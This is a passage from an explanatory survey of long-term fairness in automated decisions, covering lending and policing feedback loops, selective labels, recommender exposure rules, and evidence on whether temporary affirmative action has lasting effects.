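Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in 2020 using real data. One started from the American credit scores from 2003, with initial repayment rates of 34% for Black borrowers and 76% for white borrowers. They assumed a leg-up effect, in which getting a loan helps people become or stay able to repay. Someone unable to repay had a 10% chance of becoming able to after a rejection, and someone able to repay had a 90% chance of remaining so after getting a loan. They varied the other two chances, of becoming able to repay after getting a loan and of remaining able to after a rejection, between 10% and 90%.

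When both groups had the same chances, Black borrowers always remained behind, but demographic parity generally brought the groups close to equality. Equal opportunity did so less reliably. If people who could have repaid usually lost that ability after a rejection, the gap under equal opportunity widened the more loans helped unqualified borrowers. The gap was larger when white borrowers had better chances than Black borrowers.

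There is little evidence to support assuming a leg-up effect. Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending in which training and leadership improved repayment, but this doesn't show that being granted a loan has the same effect. The British payday loans described in the last section made borrowers more likely to miss later payments, so for those loans the assumed effect would be in the wrong direction.

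The other simulation used records of 5,278 defendants from COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict reoffending. Here "qualified" means that a person reoffends and "accepted" means that the court detains them, so lack of motivation corresponds to detention reducing reoffending. In 29% of the runs of this type, the reoffending rate kept swinging between a higher and a lower value.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that 40% of people reoffend after detention and 70% after release, and that the court detains everyone when it expects more than half to reoffend and nobody otherwise. When the rate is 70%, the court detains everyone, and the rate falls to 40%. The court then releases everyone, and the rate returns to 70%. Zhang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists whenever the standard changes smoothly with the qualification rate, but the qualification rate may swing around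 that equilibrium without ever reaching it.

When detention made reoffending more likely, no run oscillated, because a higher rate led to more detention, which raised the rate further instead of bringing it back down. None of these runs included a fairness constraint, so they don't show whether one would reduce the swings or make them larger. In the runs that did oscillate, an auditor who measured the rate in a single year could have mistaken a temporary high or low for a lasting result.

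### Which group moves towards the other

*From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) examines whether demographic parity leads groups to become equally qualified, and at what level. In the paper's model, the institution can tell exactly who is qualified, so without a constraint it accepts all qualified people and nobody else. People respond to how many qualified and unqualified members of their own group the institution accepts, and both groups respond the same way.

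If A has more qualified people, the institution equalizes selection rates in the cheapest way, as Coate and Loury's employers do. It accepts unqualified people from B, instead of turning away qualified people from A, when

A's share of the population × gain from a qualified person > B's share × loss on an unqualified person.

If the gain and loss are equal, it does this whenever A is the majority. If the loss is four times the gain, A has to make up more than 80% of the population.

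How an institution equalizes selection rates determines which group changes. Suppose that a group can settle at either 20% or 80% qualified, and that A is at 80% and B at 20%. If the institution equalizes the rates by turning away qualified people from A, it accepts only a quarter of them. B stays at 20%, and A, now selected at the same rate as B, falls to 20% too. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that this form of parity leads to equality under fairly general conditions, the main one being that qualified people are more likely to stay qualified than unqualified people are to become qualified. But the constraint never raises the institution's long-run gain, and can lower it.

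An institution that instead accepts unqualified people from B has to accept three-quarters of them. Nothing changes for A, so its qualification rate stays at 80%, and the groups can become equal only at that rate. B catches up only if accepting so many unqualified people raises its qualification rate enough, and B could get stuck at a lower rate.

In Coate and Loury's model, patronizing employers also accept unqualified people from B, and B becomes less qualified as a result. The model leaves out any benefit that unqualified people get from the job itself. Mouzannar and colleagues connect the disagreement to the mismatch hypothesis, the claim that admitting less prepared students can reduce the number who end up qualified. In their model, either side can be right, depending on how people respond.

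A parity constraint can also increase the institution's total earnings. If the groups would slowly become equal anyway, turning away qualified people from A only loses the institution money. Accepting unqualified people from B may prevent equality, but if it makes the groups equal sufficiently sooner, the institution earns more overall.

### When rejection costs one group more

Group disparities may persist even with a leg-up effect and equal treatment. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2025) model a college that admits qualified people first and satisfies equalized odds in every generation. Everyone admitted has the same high chance of being qualified in the next generation, while unqualified people who are rejected stay unqualified.

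If the college has places for 30% of people and 90% of its students end up qualified, the qualified share of both groups settles at 27%, wherever it starts. An existing gap takes longer to close when the college is more effective, because the group with more places keeps more of its advantage. In small populations, such as the candidates for a promotion or a prestigious fellowship, chance alone can repeatedly open large temporary gaps.

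The result changes if rejected members of the leading group get a little help from their contacts. If this help raises their chance of becoming qualified by 3 percentage points, Pokharel and colleagues' formulas imply that the groups settle at about 35% and 20%. If it raises their chance by 15 points, the leading group takes every place and nobody in the other group is qualified. The college treats equally qualified applicants alike throughout. The gap comes from what happens to the people it turns away, which a constraint on its decisions does not equalize.

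### What data would show which effect is stronger

To find out which effect dominates, researchers would need four numbers for each group: the chances that qualified and unqualified people will be qualified next time, after acceptance and after rejection. Zhang and colleagues admit that their four chances can be extremely hard to measure, and they had no data that followed people through successive decisions. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes a related measure of fairness, which requires the average gain in qualification from an institution's decisions to be equal across groups.

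Trends in group totals cannot supply these numbers. Mouzannar and colleagues point out that the share of American women aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree rose from 8% in 1967 to 33% in 2015, while men's share rose from 13% to 32%. The gap closed, but we can't tell from the totals how admission or rejection affected anyone's later qualifications. A group's qualification rate in an institution's own records can also change simply because different people apply, so a study would also have to follow people who stop applying.

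Comparing all accepted people with all rejected people would not show whether acceptance encourages people to stay qualified, because the accepted people had better scores to begin with. Researchers could instead compare people just above and just below a cut-off, as in the British payday loan study, or accept some marginal applicants at random, as Karlan and Zinman did in South Africa. They would later have to test everyone's qualifications, including those of the people who were rejected. Random acceptance is harder to defend in some settings, and Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of deciding bail by a coin flip.

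Even a good experiment can mislead if it reports only an average. Suppose that acceptance raises an unqualified person's chance of being qualified next time from 0.1 to 0.3 but lowers a qualified person's from 0.8 to 0.6. If half of the marginal applicants are qualified, the experiment will find no average effect. But if a constraint raises acceptance from 20% to 40% of the unqualified and from 60% to 80% of the qualified, as in the first illustration, the group's long-run qualification rate rises from 30% to 33%, because most of its members are unqualified and acceptance helps them. To detect these opposite effects, researchers would also have to test applicants before the decision, using a more accurate measure than the institution's existing score.

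## What happens when a system learns from data its own decisions produced?

Few institutions find out how the people they rejected would have done. Suppose a lender gains 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 4 units on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. In group B, 85% of applicants would repay. The lender doesn't know this, so it makes ten trial loans to people from B, and three of them default. It now estimates B's repayment rate at 70%, expects to lose half a unit on each further loan, and stops lending to B. It then gets no new repayment data from B, so the estimate stays at 70% however often the lender retrains its model. With a true repayment rate of 85%, three or more of the ten borrowers will default by chance 18% of the time.

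This is an extreme case of selective labels. Unlike the employers' low opinion of B in Coate and Loury's model, which was true because they acted on it, the lender's opinion is false and survives because the lender has stopped collecting evidence. If instead only 75% of B would repay but all ten trial borrowers did, the lender would keep lending, and defaults would soon lower its estimate. Mistakes that harm a group therefore tend to last longer than mistakes that favour it.

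### A constraint as an experiment

Demographic parity would make the lender resume lending to B. If it made 100 loans to randomly chosen people from B, about 85 of them would repay. Its record for the group would then be 92 repayments out of 110, or 84%, so it would want to keep lending to B even without the constraint. It would have expected to lose 50 units on these loans but would gain about 25. The record would still have about a one-in-ten chance of staying below 80%, and a longer trial would reduce that chance.

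Requiring a lender to approve more people from group B won't correct the lender's underestimate of the group if the extra borrowers aren't the people it underestimated. Suppose half of B is salaried and half is self-employed. The lender believes that 75% of the salaried half and 65% of the self-employed half would repay, but the true figures are 75% and 95%. If it can meet the constraint by lending to half of B or fewer, its cheapest option is to lend only to salaried people. They repay at the rate it expected, so it learns nothing about the self-employed. When the constraint ends, it lends to neither half.

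A lottery would give the lender a representative sample, but it would also give applicants no reason to qualify. The lender could instead select by score and then accept one in ten of the rejected applicants at random, which reduces the benefit of qualifying by only a tenth. The lender also has to account for each borrower's score. A constraint that admits people with low scores lowers B's average repayment rate, and a model that ignored the scores would then lower its predictions for everyone in B.

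### Why many employers can make the same mistake

In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020) show that a mistaken belief can persist even when many employers share all their records. In their model, a new firm arrives in each round and hires one worker from a set of candidates. It predicts each candidate's skill from their characteristics and the results of past hires. Firms don't know that the groups are identical, so they use a separate formula for each group in case the same characteristics predict different skill levels. Each firm wants the best worker it can get and has no reason to experiment for the benefit of later firms.

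If the first few minority hires do badly by chance, firms will underestimate the minority. How long this lasts depends on how many majority candidates apply. Suppose a minority candidate gets the job only when every majority candidate is below average. This happens in half of all rounds when there is one majority candidate, so firms soon correct their estimate, but in only one round out of 1,024 when there are ten. Komiyama and Noda proved that when each group supplies one candidate per round, the average loss from bad hires approaches zero. When there is one minority candidate and the number of majority candidates exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of hires (ten candidates for 1,000 hires, for example), there is a substantial chance that firms never hire from the minority again.

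One remedy is a subsidy for hiring from groups that firms know little about. For each candidate, the government pays the difference between the firm's best estimate of their skill and the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data. This difference shrinks as firms hire more people from the group. Komiyama and Noda prefer to end the subsidy once the difference is small enough, because ordinary variation among candidates then produces enough new data. By their bounds, with a hundred times as many hires, a permanent subsidy would cost about ten times as much, but the cost of the temporary one would hardly change.

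The Rooney Rule, which began in American football, requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. In a model of hiring under this rule, a firm interviews two finalists and learns something new about each. A minority candidate can then overcome a low estimate of their ability by interviewing well, if interviews are informative enough. But when most candidates come from the majority, the second-best of them is often better than the best minority candidate, so a permanent rule wastes interview places. In simulations with ten majority and two minority candidates per round, firms hired worse workers under a permanent rule than under no rule. When the rule ended after 100 rounds, they hired better workers and hired more fairly.

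These results are more encouraging than Coate and Loury's because skills in the model are fixed, so firms only need better data. Komiyama and Noda note that if workers chose whether to acquire skills, underestimation would also discourage minority workers from doing so. The false belief could then become true before anyone corrected it.

### Measured and true disparity

An institution that wants to check its own fairness also has to estimate how the people it rejected would have done. In their paper on selective labels, Valdrighi and colleagues analyse what happens when it uses a second model to fill in these missing outcomes. For the gap in qualification rates, they find that

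measured gap = true gap + (A's rejection rate × A's error) − (B's rejection rate × B's error),

where a group's error is the amount by which the second model overestimates the qualified share of its rejected members. Take the employer in the very first example, which rejected 44 out of 100 people from A and 56 out of 100 from B. Suppose the second model is right about A but predicts that half of the people rejected from B are qualified, when only 8 of the 56 are. B's measured qualification rate is then 60%, the same as A's, so the employer sees no gap when the true gap is 20 points.

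Valdrighi and colleagues proved that the true gap stays below 5 points if the measured gap and the difference between the two error terms are both below 2.5 points. The institution can't observe these errors, but it can estimate them from accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. If it accepted one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each accepted applicant stands in for nine who were rejected. This works only if everyone the institution now rejects had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. A fixed threshold does not meet this condition because applicants below it have no chance of acceptance.

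The SELLF method uses reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. It penalizes the policy when the measured gap between groups is more than half the tolerated gap, or when the accepted people differ too much from the rejected ones. The second penalty leads the policy to accept some doubtful applicants, whose outcomes then improve the estimates.

In simulated lending, a policy trained only for profit left a 38-point gap between groups in true positive rates, and three existing methods that checked fairness only among accepted people left gaps of 30 to 41 points. The SELLF method reduced the gap to 3–5 points, about as well as a method with access to everyone's true outcomes, but the lender earned 23% less than under the profit-only policy. In a simulation based on a Brazilian school exam, no method got the gap in qualifications below 12 points, because students' starting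 positions mattered more than who was selected.

### When police find crime where they look

Police departments use predictive policing software to forecast where crime will happen and decide where to patrol. Officers discover crimes only in the places they visit, and the department adds these discoveries to the data for the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its one officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

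If areas A and B have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, all patrols eventually go to B, even though B has only 52% of the crime.

Ensign and colleagues' correction discards more records from the area that police visit more often. The table shows 1,000 days on which 90% of patrols go to area A.

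| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9.9 |

The records that remain are in the ratio 10 to 11, the same as the crime rates, so the split of patrols moves towards the correct one. Residents' crime reports reach the department wherever its officers are, so they weaken the loop, but they don't eliminate it. If reports and discoveries count equally and the crime rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, the paper's formula gives A 27% of patrols instead of a third.

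Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents. Estimates of drug use implied that 57% of patrols should go to the busier area. The uncorrected urn model sent all of them there, while the corrected one settled near 57%. They then tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial program that assumes each crime temporarily raises the risk of others nearby. The corrected forecasts were noisy but varied around the right split. The correction only filters the input data, so a department could use it without changing the software.

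It does assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere, because discarding records can't make up for crimes that nobody reported. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against this assumption. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that simulated crime in Bogotá and found that districts where victims reported fewer crimes had fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had.

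Semsar and colleagues ran their own simulation to compare PredPol with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers to places where past crimes cluster. It replays Baltimore's crime records for 300 days from January 2019. Each day, the software assigns officers to neighbourhoods, and each officer has a 50% chance of detecting any crime there. The next day's data include only the crimes officers detected and, in some settings, the 40% that residents report. They ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), whether residents' reports were included, and whether the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

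On average, PredPol led police to detect the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest gap in average police share between Black and White neighbourhoods. But its results often became less equal over time, as the table shows.

| Settings (out of 8) in which inequality grew | PredPol | Hot spots, one month of data | Hot spots, a year or more of data |
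|---|---|---|---|
| Police numbers across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in police share relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes were in the data. With assault records, PredPol moved police towards Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes it usually moved them towards White ones. Whenever a racial gap shrank, police had started out concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other's. If the trend had continued, the gap would have closed and then opened in the opposite direction.

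The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, applies one reporting rate to the whole city, and leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols. It also has no fairness constraint, so it can't show whether one would have slowed the feedback loop.

### Recommendations that create popularity

Online platforms collect most of their data on the items they choose to show. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how this makes popular items more popular. People click mainly on items near the top of a list, and the system treats those clicks as a sign of relevance and ranks the same items highly again. More accurate predictions would not fully solve this, because a tiny difference in predicted relevance can still decide which item gets most of the attention.

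Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, tested what happens when a platform applies a fairness rule to every list of people it suggests. They simulated a social network of 1,000 members, 65% of them from a majority group whose members started with 30% more connections on average. Members with more connections looked at suggestions more often and accepted more of them. Without the rule, majority members had 60% more connections than minority members after 2,500 steps.

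One rule, a form of demographic parity, gave each group exposure in proportion to its size. It reduced the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of members. The gap in connections grew more slowly under this rule, but it still grew because people more often accepted suggestions to connect with majority members.

A second rule equalized the average number of new connections each group could expect from being suggested. It worked as intended, since 65.4% of the suggested people who gained a connection came from the majority. But each connection also counts for the person who received the suggestion. Counting both people, 68.7% of new connections went to majority members, which implies that they made up about 72% of those who accepted a suggestion. The gap therefore kept growing under this rule too. By the end, minority members had on average only 2.1 more connections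 under the first rule than with no rule, and 2.6 more under the second.

In a simplified model, Akpinar and colleagues proved that a platform can keep the groups' average networks equal by continually adjusting how often it suggests each group as the network changes. This adjustment corrects only for who is suggested, so the platform needs a separate remedy if one group also looks at more suggestions or accepts more of them.

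The choice of rule also affects who stays on a platform. In an example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform has two groups of 100 users and one group of 10, and it shows each user one of three creators. The large groups prefer the first creator, the small group prefers the second, and hardly anyone wants the third. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, the second creator reaches less than 5% of users and almost certainly leaves. The small group's satisfaction then falls from 0.9 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

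Suppose the platform guarantees every creator an audience of 30. The second creator stays, but 30 people have to see the third creator's work, and total satisfaction falls by about 20% in the short run. If the platform instead guarantees audiences in proportion to demand, as equal opportunity would suggest, the second creator can still have 30 viewers while the third has almost none, and satisfaction falls by only 5.5%. De Pasquale and colleagues add that equal minimum audiences could be better if the third creator were the only source of some viewpoint. Creators might also improve once they have an audience.

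The platform can meet its target across many lists rather than in each one. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a method that raises a group's scores in proportion to how far the group has fallen behind its target. A news site could then give sports writers most of their exposure at weekends, when more readers want sports news.

### When badly served users leave

A service can appear to improve because it is losing the people it serves worst. Suppose a speech recognizer gets 10% of phrases wrong for group A and 30% for group B, whose accent is less common in the training data. If the groups are the same size, the average error rate is 20%. If people from B leave until they are only a tenth of users, the average drops to 12%. Even if B's error rate then rose to 40%, the average would be only 13%. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out this effect in the model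 of Hashimoto and colleagues, where one group almost vanished from the data.

The loss is faster if newcomers resemble existing users. In another example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform has 495 users from one group and 505 from another. In each round it recommends something to 40% of the first group and 50% of the second. Everyone else leaves and is replaced by newcomers, who come from the two groups in proportion to their sizes at the start of the round. On average, the first group falls to 470 after one round and about 263 after ten, and it keeps shrinking.

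Hashimoto and colleagues' simplest example of unstable equality works like an audio app that has to choose one playback speed for everyone. Group A wants it one unit faster than normal, and group B wants it one unit slower. A user's dissatisfaction is the square of the difference between the app's speed and their preferred speed, and the share of users who stay falls as dissatisfaction rises. Each group gains the same number of new users every round. The app minimizes average dissatisfaction, so when the groups are the same size, it chooses the normal speed and loses equal numbers from both. But if A becomes slightly larger, the app chooses a slightly faster speed, which keeps more of A and drives away more of B. With the paper's retention formula, a small difference in size grows by about 10% a round.

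If the app instead minimized the dissatisfaction of whichever group was worse off, it would stay at the normal speed, and the difference in size would shrink by almost two-thirds each round. Most services don't know their users' groups, so Hashimoto and colleagues use distributionally robust optimization, which gives extra weight in training to the cases the model handles worst. The developer needs to know only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. In an experiment with paid online workers who used a text autocomplete tool, this method left minority users more satisfied than standard training did. The method works best when errors differ more between groups than within them. Otherwise, much of the extra weight goes to difficult cases in groups that already get good service.

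### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they come into use. Developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The Act counts hiring, college admissions and credit scoring as high-risk, but not a social network's friend suggestions. Article 15 sets no numerical limit and doesn't specify which groups or outcomes a developer should compare. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if an employer replaces its model once a year with one trained on new records.

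An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

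## Do the gains last after the constraint is lifted?

A temporary constraint can have a lasting effect by bringing a group close enough to a better equilibrium to reach it unaided. In the original three-result example, the smaller target did this but the equal-selection rule did not. A constraint can also have a lasting effect by changing the conditions that determine the equilibrium, for example by making it easier for the next generation to qualify.

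### A rule for first jobs only

Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, model a constraint that applies only at the start of workers' careers. Workers begin in an entry-level market, where firms must hire the same share of each group. They later move to a permanent market without this rule, where firms hire anyone with a good enough record of past work. Ability has the same distribution in both groups, but group B starts with a worse reputation, defined as the share of a group's members who have recently done good work in skilled jobs. A worse reputation makes training more costly for everyone in the group, because groups of lower social standing have fewer resources to offer their members.

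Since training costs B more, firms can meet the entry rule only by requiring less training from B's applicants. The people they hire from B are as able as those from A, but fewer of them are qualified. Suppose that workers who make an effort do well 90% of the time, and that without effort qualified workers do well 50% of the time and unqualified workers 20%. If 70% of qualified workers and 40% of unqualified workers find the effort worthwhile, 78% of qualified workers and 48% of unqualified workers do well. If 60% of A's entrants and 40% of B's are qualified, 66% of A's entrants and 60% of B's do well.

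A 20-point gap in qualifications has become a 6-point gap in performance. B's reputation therefore moves closer to A's, training gets cheaper for B's next generation, and firms can require more of that generation. Hu and Chen prove that the two reputations eventually become equal. From then on, one standard selects the same share of each group, so the rule no longer affects whom firms hire. If firms used one standard from the beginning, they would hire fewer people from B, and B's reputation could stay lower indefinitely.

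Hu and Chen also prove that when firms want more skilled workers than they can find, nobody is worse off in the long run under the rule than under a single standard. The people in group A who lose entry-level jobs would not have gone on to permanent jobs.

The model's assumptions rule out patronizing. Unlike in Coate and Loury's model, nobody gets in untrained, however low B's standard is, because firms see exactly how much training each applicant has and applicants train just enough to meet the standard. In Hu and Chen's permanent market, firms also judge people only by their own records, so a low opinion of B cannot hold its members back.

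The proof also assumes that a gap in performance never causes a larger gap in the next generation's qualifications. If the 6-point gap above made training so much harder for B that the gap in qualifications grew to 24 points, the groups would move apart even under the rule. The remaining gap could also persist if a government repealed the rule while B's reputation was still lower, because firms would again take fewer people from B.

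### A stereotype made in the laboratory

Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, created a stereotype among 268 participants and then tried to remove it with a temporary subsidy. Each participant played a firm, a green worker or a purple worker for the whole session. Each round, a computer paired workers and firms at random. The worker decided whether to pay for training, and the firm, which knew only the worker's colour, decided whether to hire. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. The table shows their payoffs when training costs 200 tokens, each worth one cent.

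| | Firm hires | Firm does not hire |
|---|---|---|
| Worker trains | Worker 1,600, firm 1,600 | Worker 800, firm 1,200 |
| Worker does not train | Worker 1,400, firm 400 | Worker 1,200, firm 1,200 |

A firm should hire if it thinks the chance that the worker has trained is at least two-thirds, and a worker should train if the chance of being hired is at least two-thirds. Both "train and hire" and "don't train and don't hire" are therefore equilibria, and the firm and the worker both earn more in the first.

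Each session had four stages. For the first ten rounds, training cost green workers 200 tokens and purple workers 600, so purple workers lost money by training, whatever the firm did. For the next ten rounds, training cost everyone 200. For the ten or twenty rounds after that, firms received a subsidy for each purple worker they hired, trained or not. The last ten rounds had no subsidy. Throughout, participants could see how often workers of each colour had trained and been hired, averaged over all earlier rounds.

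Firms treated the two groups unequally even when costs were equal. In the second stage, 86% of green workers and 61% of purple workers trained, and firms hired 87% and 57% of them. In the last round of that stage, firms hired 79% of green workers and 43% of purple ones, so the gap showed no sign of closing. Three of the 15 sessions had no clear gap in hiring. Dianat and colleagues left them out of their main analysis of the subsidies but report that including them does not change the conclusions.

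Without a subsidy, a firm needed a two-thirds chance that a worker was trained for hiring to be profitable. A subsidy of 200 tokens lowered that threshold to a half, and a subsidy of 900 made it profitable to hire any purple worker.

| | Small subsidy, 10 rounds | Large subsidy, 10 rounds | Small subsidy, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple workers hired before the subsidy | 52% | 53% | 66% |
| Purple workers hired during it | 70% | 86% | 98% |
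| Purple workers hired afterwards | 42% | 47% | 76% |
| Green workers hired afterwards | 72% | 93% | 94% |
| Purple workers who trained afterwards | 48% | 50% | 72% |
| Firms' average belief that a purple worker would train: before | 49% | 51% | 66% |
| The same belief during the subsidy | 58% | 60% | 87% |
| The same belief afterwards | 51% | 49% | 83% |

While the subsidies lasted, firms hired purple workers at least about as often as green ones. After the subsidies ended, the hiring gap was 30 points in the first column, 46 in the second and 18 in the third. Purple workers' hiring rate was about 9 points higher after the long subsidy than before it, but this increase could be due to chance.

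The researchers also used firms' reported beliefs to calculate what share would choose a purple worker over one of the other colour if they could hire only one person. Before the subsidies, the share was between 3% and 11%. It rose to 48% under the short small subsidy and to more than 90% under the other two, then fell to 7% and 3% after the short subsidies and 25% after the long one.

### Why beliefs barely moved

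Participants earned money for accurately reporting how likely they thought their partner was to train or hire, and these beliefs account for most of the relapse. Under the short subsidies, firms' average estimate of the chance that a purple worker would train rose to just under 60%. That was high enough to make hiring worthwhile with a subsidy, but without one the chance had to be at least two-thirds. After the long subsidy, the average estimate stayed at 83%, and firms kept hiring about three-quarters of purple workers.

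The change was small partly because purple workers responded cautiously. In both versions with a short subsidy, they still trained less often than green workers, although firms were now hiring both groups at similar rates. The change was also small because the averages on the screen covered the whole session. If purple workers trained 10% of the time in the first stage, 50% in the second and 80% during a ten-round subsidy, the screen would show only 47% at the end of the subsidy. Ten more rounds at 80% would raise it to 55%. Participants partly allowed for this, since their beliefs about purple workers were more optimistic than the displayed averages. An employer that retrained a predictor on all its past records, weighting old and new equally, would not make this adjustment.

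The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of a subsidy's length. The main analysis includes only three sessions with the long subsidy, and firms in those sessions already thought purple workers had a 66% chance of training, almost exactly the chance they needed. Beliefs rose by 19 points in the first ten rounds of the long subsidy and 9 points under the short one, although the payments up to then had been identical. Dianat and colleagues infer that participants took the policy's length into account from the start. The more favourable starting point could also explain part of the difference.

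This game leaves out the patronizing effect. Training gains a worker 200 tokens if they are certain to be hired and loses them 400 if they are certain to be rejected, so a better chance of being hired always encourages training. Purple workers so trained more under the subsidy than after it. By contrast, participants in Feltovich and colleagues' study, who faced Coate and Loury's incentives, invested more after the rule ended. Discrimination returned in this game even though the policy could not weaken anyone's incentive to train.

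Selective labels cannot explain the return either, because firms learned after every round whether the worker had trained, even if they had not hired that worker. Real employers get less evidence that could correct a low opinion.

### Federal contractors after their contracts ended

Evidence from real employers is more encouraging. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson issued in 1965 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required firms with federal contracts to take affirmative action. A firm with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to write a yearly plan for each workplace. The plan set goals for any type of job where the firm employed fewer minority workers than expected from the local supply of qualified people. The duty ended when the firm stopped being a contractor.

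Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used the staffing reports that larger private firms had to file between 1978 and 2004. The main sample contains 36,030 workplaces whose firms became contractors during that period and later stopped. Miller compared them with about 162,000 workplaces whose firms never had a contract, and also used differences in when firms won and lost contracts. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees followed the same trend in both groups. In the five years after it, the share rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points more at the contractors, from a starting level of about 14%.

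The share rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract. In the main estimate, its growth slowed from about 0.32 points a year to 0.17 when the contract ended, but the gains were still visible more than a decade later. Miller argues that earlier research underestimated the order's effect because it compared current contractors with all other firms. Some of those firms were former contractors that had kept their gains, which made the difference look smaller.

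Miller gives several reasons to doubt that former contractors continued their efforts because they hoped for another contract. Firms with more Black employees had not been more likely to win a first contract. After four years without a contract, a former contractor had about an 8% chance of getting one the next year, close to the chance for firms that had never had one. The Black share of employees grew just as fast at workplaces that never regained a contract as at those that later did.

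Miller's preferred explanation is that the duty led employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as personnel specialists, job tests and links with schools or employment agencies, which they would keep after the duty ended. If employers had judged Black applicants less accurately than white ones, as in Phelps's model, better screening would raise Black hiring. Other research found that contractors used more screening methods than similar non-contractors. But Miller's data do not record how employers screened, and Miller could not rule out that Black employees referred friends or that employers changed their opinions of Black workers.

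The result may not apply to later years. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022), a US Census Bureau working paper, applied a similar method to the years 2000 to 2014. It found that becoming a contractor had no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group, so there were no gains that could last after a firm stopped being a contractor. Even random audits made no difference, which suggests weak enforcement.

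### Police forces after court orders

Courts imposed much stricter duties on American police forces that lost or settled discrimination suits. In one case, they ordered Alabama's state police to hire or promote one Black officer for every white one until the upper ranks were at least 25% Black. Miller and Segal (2012) found in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?* that such plans raised Black employment by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends. They found no erosion of these gains in the 15 years after the plans ended.

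An earlier version, Miller and Segal (2008), gives more detail on the comparison, which covers 479 large state and local agencies from 1973 to 2005. Courts imposed plans on 117 of them, and 67 of those plans ended during the period, after an average of 14 years. While in force, the plans that later ended had produced the same yearly gains as those that continued. After a plan ended, the agency's Black share stopped catching up with the local population's but kept pace with the share at agencies that had never been sued. Within 15 years, it was more than 4 percentage points behind the share at agencies whose plans continued, and more than 7 points behind in the higher ranks.

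These agencies still had room to improve when their plans ended. The Black share of their staff was 3.5 to 6.7 percentage points below the Black share of the local population, depending on the type of job.

Miller and Segal also say hiring may have returned to its old pattern while slow turnover hid the change. Older officers are more likely to be white, so most retirees are white. Suppose 200 of a force's 1,000 officers are Black, and 36 officers leave each year, about 4 of them Black. If the force replaces them with 4 Black recruits and 32 white ones, its Black share stays at 20%, although only 11% of its recruits are Black. The share would start to fall only when the Black officers hired under the plan reached retirement.

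### Why the laboratory and the field may differ

Dianat and colleagues measured new hiring decisions in every round, while the field studies measured everyone on the payroll. A sudden drop in hiring would show up immediately in the laboratory data but only gradually in the payroll data. College admissions data are like the laboratory data because each year's class is new.

But slow turnover cannot explain why the Black share at former contractors kept rising. That requires the Black share of recruits to be higher than that of the people who leave. If a workplace is 14% Black, replaces a fifth of its staff each year with recruits who are 20% Black, and loses people of all groups at the same rate, its Black share will be about 15% after a year and will keep rising towards 20%. So if a temporary duty permanently changes how an employer recruits, the workforce can keep changing for years after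 the duty ends.

The firms in the experiment had no recruitment methods to improve and no employees to recommend others, so the subsidy could have a lasting effect only by changing their beliefs. For an employer that uses a predictor, the records it gathers under a constraint could have a more lasting effect, as they did for the lender that underestimated B's repayment rate.

The field studies do not show that the groups' qualifications became more equal. A contract or court order usually affected one employer among many, so it hardly changed the overall reward for acquiring skills. Miller therefore considers it unlikely that workers' investment in skills explains why the gains lasted. The laboratory subsidy changed every firm's incentives at once, so the experiment is a closer test of whether a whole group can leave a bad equilibrium.

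### When equal groups drift apart

Even if a constraint makes two groups exactly equal, chance can separate them again, as in the college model of Pokharel and colleagues. When the college had places for 10% of people and each group had 100 members, the widest gap over 100 simulated generations averaged about half the gap that would exist if one group held every place.

Such gaps eventually close unless rejected members of the leading group get help from their contacts. If the college has places for 30% of people, the model's formulas imply that a small gap halves in about five generations when 90% of its students end up qualified, and in about 48 generations when 99% do.

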